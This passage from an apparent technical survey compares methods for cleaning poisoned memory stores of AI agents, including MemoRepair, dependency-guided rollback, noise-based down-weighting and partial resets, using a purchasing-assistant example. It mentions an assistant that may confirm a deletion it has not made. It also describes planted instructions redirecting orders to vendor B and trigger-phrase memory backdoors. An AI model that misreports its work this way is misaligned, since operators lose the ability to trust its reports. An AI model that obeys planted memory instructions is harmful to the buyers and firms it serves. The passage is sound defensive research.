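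The remaining class was entangled poison, a harmful instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. For example, a partner's note might correctly list plant A as the only maker of part K but also contain an instruction to send all replacement orders to vendor B. None of the automatic procedures that preserve genuine content removed any of these entries. Munirathinam suggests that future tools might cut out the harmful words and keep the rest, but for now these memories need the human review described earlier.

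*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a memory store without using provenance or resetting the store. The method adds a little random noise to each memory's vector and measures how the vector responds. Memories with unusual responses lose weight in searches, and after repeated rounds the agent rarely retrieves them. A genuine memory can regain weight if it proves useful, so wrongly reducing its weight does less damage than deleting it would.

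This reduced the success of one backdoor attack by more than 95% on an agent that handles health records. The attack plants memories that respond to a trigger phrase. There is less reason to expect the method to work on a plain false statement. Two of the three parts of the score depend only on the angle between the original vector and its noisy copy. If all vectors have the same length, as they do with many embedding models, random noise changes that angle by about the same amount on average, whatever the memory contains.

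After any clean-up, the operator needs to check the memory store itself. *MemSecBench* (2026) is a set of 310 test cases that follow a planted memory from its creation to its attempted removal. It tests whether the agent has removed the poison and kept the genuine memories, without treating the agent's own report as proof. An operator who asks the purchasing assistant to forget vendor B should also inspect what remains, because the assistant may confirm a deletion it has not made.

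### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

The labels and polynomials described earlier show which conclusions still have support before anything leaves the store. MemoRepair, the method of Zhao and colleagues, takes every affected item out of use first and then tries to rebuild it:

1. **Withdraw.** The software follows the recorded links forward from the bad source. For the purchasing assistant, it would withdraw both web claims and the three conclusions that used them.
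2. **Rebuild.** It looks for a way to recreate each conclusion from what remains. The assistant could recreate d1, that part K cannot be ordered, from the stock reply. It would have nothing from which to rebuild d2, the recommendation of vendor B.
3. **Validate and republish.** A rebuilt item returns to use only if it passes the relevant tests and everything it depends on has also returned. The summary would stay withdrawn if rebuilding it required both conclusions.

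During the repair, a buyer may get no answer about part K, but will not get a contaminated one. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the first step, the repair took about half as long, but every affected item remained available until the repair ended.

Rebuilding can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses which items are worth the work. If item i has value wᵢ and repair cost cᵢ, it looks for the set S with the largest total

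Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ), over all i in S

where λ determines how heavily cost counts. An item can be in S only if its prerequisites are too. Suppose a conclusion has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, while a report that needs it has a value of 5 and a cost of 4. With λ at 0.3, the setting in the main experiments, the conclusion contributes −0.5 and the report 3.8. Rebuilding the conclusion is not worthwhile by itself, but rebuilding both gives 3.3. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

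Zhao and colleagues tested this on records of agents using tools (ToolBench) and working over long periods (MemoryArena). These are the shares of potentially repairable items that MemoRepair returned to use:

| What happened to the source | ToolBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Corrected | 45.1% | 33.1% |
| Replaced by a new version of a tool | 36.5% | 17.0% |

Attempting every possible repair recovered only slightly more than MemoRepair did, for example 24.6% instead of 22.4% after deletions on ToolBench. MemoRepair recovered 91–94% as much with 57–76% of the effort, so its selection method works well.

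The low totals instead reflect the many items that could not be rebuilt without the missing source. After a deletion on MemoryArena, about 19 in 20 potentially repairable items stayed out of use. Pruning was therefore almost as destructive as a reset for the affected part of the store, but it left unrelated memories intact.

### When one link in a hundred is missing

MemoRepair left none of the affected items in use. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, left 70–94% of those items available, and 92–99.7% of the agents' later actions still used invalid information.

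The comparison shows that deleting or updating a source in these systems does not clean up what they derived from it. It is weaker evidence of how well MemoRepair would perform in practice. MemoRepair's zero was guaranteed because the experiment gave it a complete record of which items influenced which others, and its first step withdraws everything on that record. The six other systems had no comparable procedure.

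A more useful test removed some of the links at random:

| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

The damage is so large because one missing link can hide everything further along the chain. If p is the share of missing links, the results are close to

1 − (1 − p)¹⁹

which gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62% for the four levels of loss. The store behaved roughly as if the software could find each affected item only by following 19 links in a row. Real graphs are less regular, with some items close to the source and others reachable by several routes, but the formula shows how quickly small gaps add up.

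This is the strongest evidence in favour of starting again. Pruning could leave a third of the contaminated items in use even when a company's logs miss only 2% of the links, a rate the company might consider excellent. Restoring an old copy doesn't depend on those links.

Extra links do less harm than missing ones, because the software can try to rebuild a sound item that it withdrew by mistake, but it never examines an item whose link is missing. An operator who intends to prune should therefore record too many links rather than too few.

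A final check of only the rebuilt items' format let through 88.6% of the bad ones, and a check of only their performance on test tasks let through 29.8%. The combined checks let none through in this experiment, but Zhao and colleagues caution that an item that passes them is not guaranteed to be correct in every future situation. For example, a rebuilt summary about suppliers could be well formed and useful for most questions but still name the wrong vendor.

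### Repairing the answer as well as the memory

A buyer who has received a bad recommendation needs a corrected answer as well as a clean memory store. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called dependency-guided rollback that tries to provide both. It begins once someone has identified the false memories.

1. **Trace.** While the agent works, its software records which memories, tool results and earlier steps each new step used. The method follows these links forward from the false memories. A step is not suspect merely because it happened later.
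2. **Check for independent support.** A suspect step stays if it also relied on a memory or tool result that the false memories did not affect.
3. **Replay selectively.** The method deletes the false memories, sets aside the unsupported steps, and reruns those that could affect the final answer. It always writes a new final answer.

The support check is deliberately lenient and keeps any step with at least one sound source, even if that source supports only part of the step. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a travel plan containing a destination and a budget stays even if its only unaffected source supports just the destination.

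For the purchasing assistant, the check would rightly keep d1 because the stock reply supports it. But it would probably also keep the saved summary, including the recommendation of vendor B, because the summary links through d1 to the same reply. Under de Kleer's labels, the summary would be withdrawn because every conclusion in it must have support.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories included planted claims, outdated facts, facts about the wrong user and inaccurate summaries. Recovery means the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. Recurrence is the share of recovered cases that failed again when a fresh agent received the repaired memory and the same request.

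| Method | Recovery | Recurrence | Genuine memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Deleting all the memories retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| The same, but replaying every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

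Dependency-guided rollback recovered more than twice as many cases as a full reset. The reset did badly because the agent needed its memories to answer, and the version tested did not restore them from another source. For example, an AI travel agent with an empty memory cannot book the user's preferred kind of hotel. The result would probably be different for a document index that the operator could rebuild from clean sources.

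Replaying every step compares better with selective pruning. It still started by deleting the known false memories, but then reran all the agent's memory reads, plans, claims and tool actions rather than a selected few. It recovered almost as many cases, and far fewer of them failed again.

Multiplying the recovery rate by the share of recovered cases that did not fail again gives roughly 33% for the reset, 63% for dependency-guided rollback, 68% for repairs planned by a language model, and 78% for replaying every step. On this measure, selective replay no longer comes first. Its advantage is that it took about a quarter as many model calls as replaying everything. Eighteen extra calls are reasonable for checking one large purchase, but replaying a year of an assistant's work could take a very large number.

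The recurrence figure also makes dependency-guided rollback look worse against poisoning than it probably is. Recurrence was 78.1% for outdated memories, and the published percentages are consistent with 25 recurrences among 32 recovered cases of that kind and 9 among the other 96 (about 9%). An outdated memory needs a correct replacement as well as deletion, and the measure counts a missing fact as a failure, so even a fully reset agent with no false memories could fail again.

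A second test, on 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, supports this reading. Every case had at least one planted memory, and most had several. Dependency-guided rollback recovered 68% of the cases, compared with 54% for the next-best method and 6% for a full reset. Only 5.9% of the cases it recovered failed again.

The two tests provide little evidence about pruning derived claims. In the main test, the support check approved 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the method quarantined none. In the second test, the method quarantined one. The good results came mainly from deleting memories already known to be false and rerunning the steps that had used them.

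The support check helped only slightly. Without it, recovery rose from 85.3% to 88.0%, the share of genuine memories kept fell from 100% to 98.6%, and model calls rose from 5.7 to 6.5 per case. A stricter check might help more, but it would need to establish that the remaining evidence supports the whole memory.

### When the assistant has saved its own conclusion

An assistant can turn a withdrawn claim into a new memory that the store treats as current. In the main experiment of the September 2026 revocation study by Shen and colleagues, described earlier, filtering out revoked policies stopped every unsafe action. But the researchers discarded each agent's decision after recording it, so no decision could become a new memory.

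In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the test with Graphiti, and 714 of 1,620 runs ended in an unsafe decision based on the old policy. They saved each unsafe decision to memory and gave new agents three related tasks, this time with a filter that hid the old policy.

| How the decision entered memory | Decisions stored as current | Unsafe on task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
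| Written directly as a record | 356 of 356 | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Through Graphiti's normal import | 22 of 358 | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The filter correctly removed the old policy but left the first agent's decision in place because nothing had marked that decision as invalid. The same would happen if an operator quarantined the web claims about plant A but left the assistant's recommendation of vendor B in memory.

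Graphiti's normal import limited the damage because it stored only 43 of the decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. The next agent acted unsafely in 19 of the 22 runs where a decision remained current. A low average rate of unsafe actions should therefore not much reassure an operator whose system keeps careful records of its agents' decisions.

Asking a second agent did not help much when it used the same store. The researchers asked it, in a separate question, which action the policy required. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, the second agent also chose it in 96.3% of cases if the first decision was in memory, and in 81.7% if it was not. The second agent had retrieved the same old policy. Filtering out that policy for every agent from the beginning prevented all the unsafe decisions, so withdrawing a claim quickly can work if the withdrawal takes effect before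 any agent has acted on the claim.

A partial reset may be the best option when the withdrawal comes later and the derivation records are poor. The operator could delete everything the assistant had written since the attack, withdraw the bad feed, and keep the claims imported from other feeds. The purchasing assistant would lose all three of its conclusions but keep the partner's document and the stock reply. The next time a buyer asked, it could work out again that part K was unavailable.

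This requires only a reliable label for each feed, a separate layer for the assistant's own writing, and an approximate date for the attack. Some useful conclusions would be lost, but the operator would not have to trace each one. False claims that had entered another trusted feed would remain, so the operator would still have to check whether the partner had copied the page.

### What remains outside the store

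Neither pruning nor starting again can cancel an order the assistant has already sent to vendor B. Uyar's method does not aim to address past outputs or outside effects, and Wang and colleagues' method aims to address only the agent's own memory and record of work. If replay reruns a step that placed an order, the company may receive two deliveries. The operator needs to rerun such steps in a test environment, or use tools that can recognise a repeated order or cancel the first one.

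Other people may also have copies of the false claim. A buyer may have forwarded the assistant's summary to a colleague, or the partner's own assistant may have saved it. The operator can warn the recipients only if it still has a record of who received the summary, so there is good reason to archive a contaminated store before resetting the live one.

Cleaning the store also does not remove what a model learned from the false claim in training. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a small set of trained weights that adapts a language model to using tools. They measured how often the agent still used outdated stored items and how completely the model had stopped reproducing the training material it was meant to forget.

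| Repair | Actions using outdated items | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Cleaning the store barely changed the weights, and most of the outdated items remained in use after the weights were adjusted. Retraining the weights from the remaining data raised the forgetting score to 91.8% but required 8.4 times as much computing as adjusting them.
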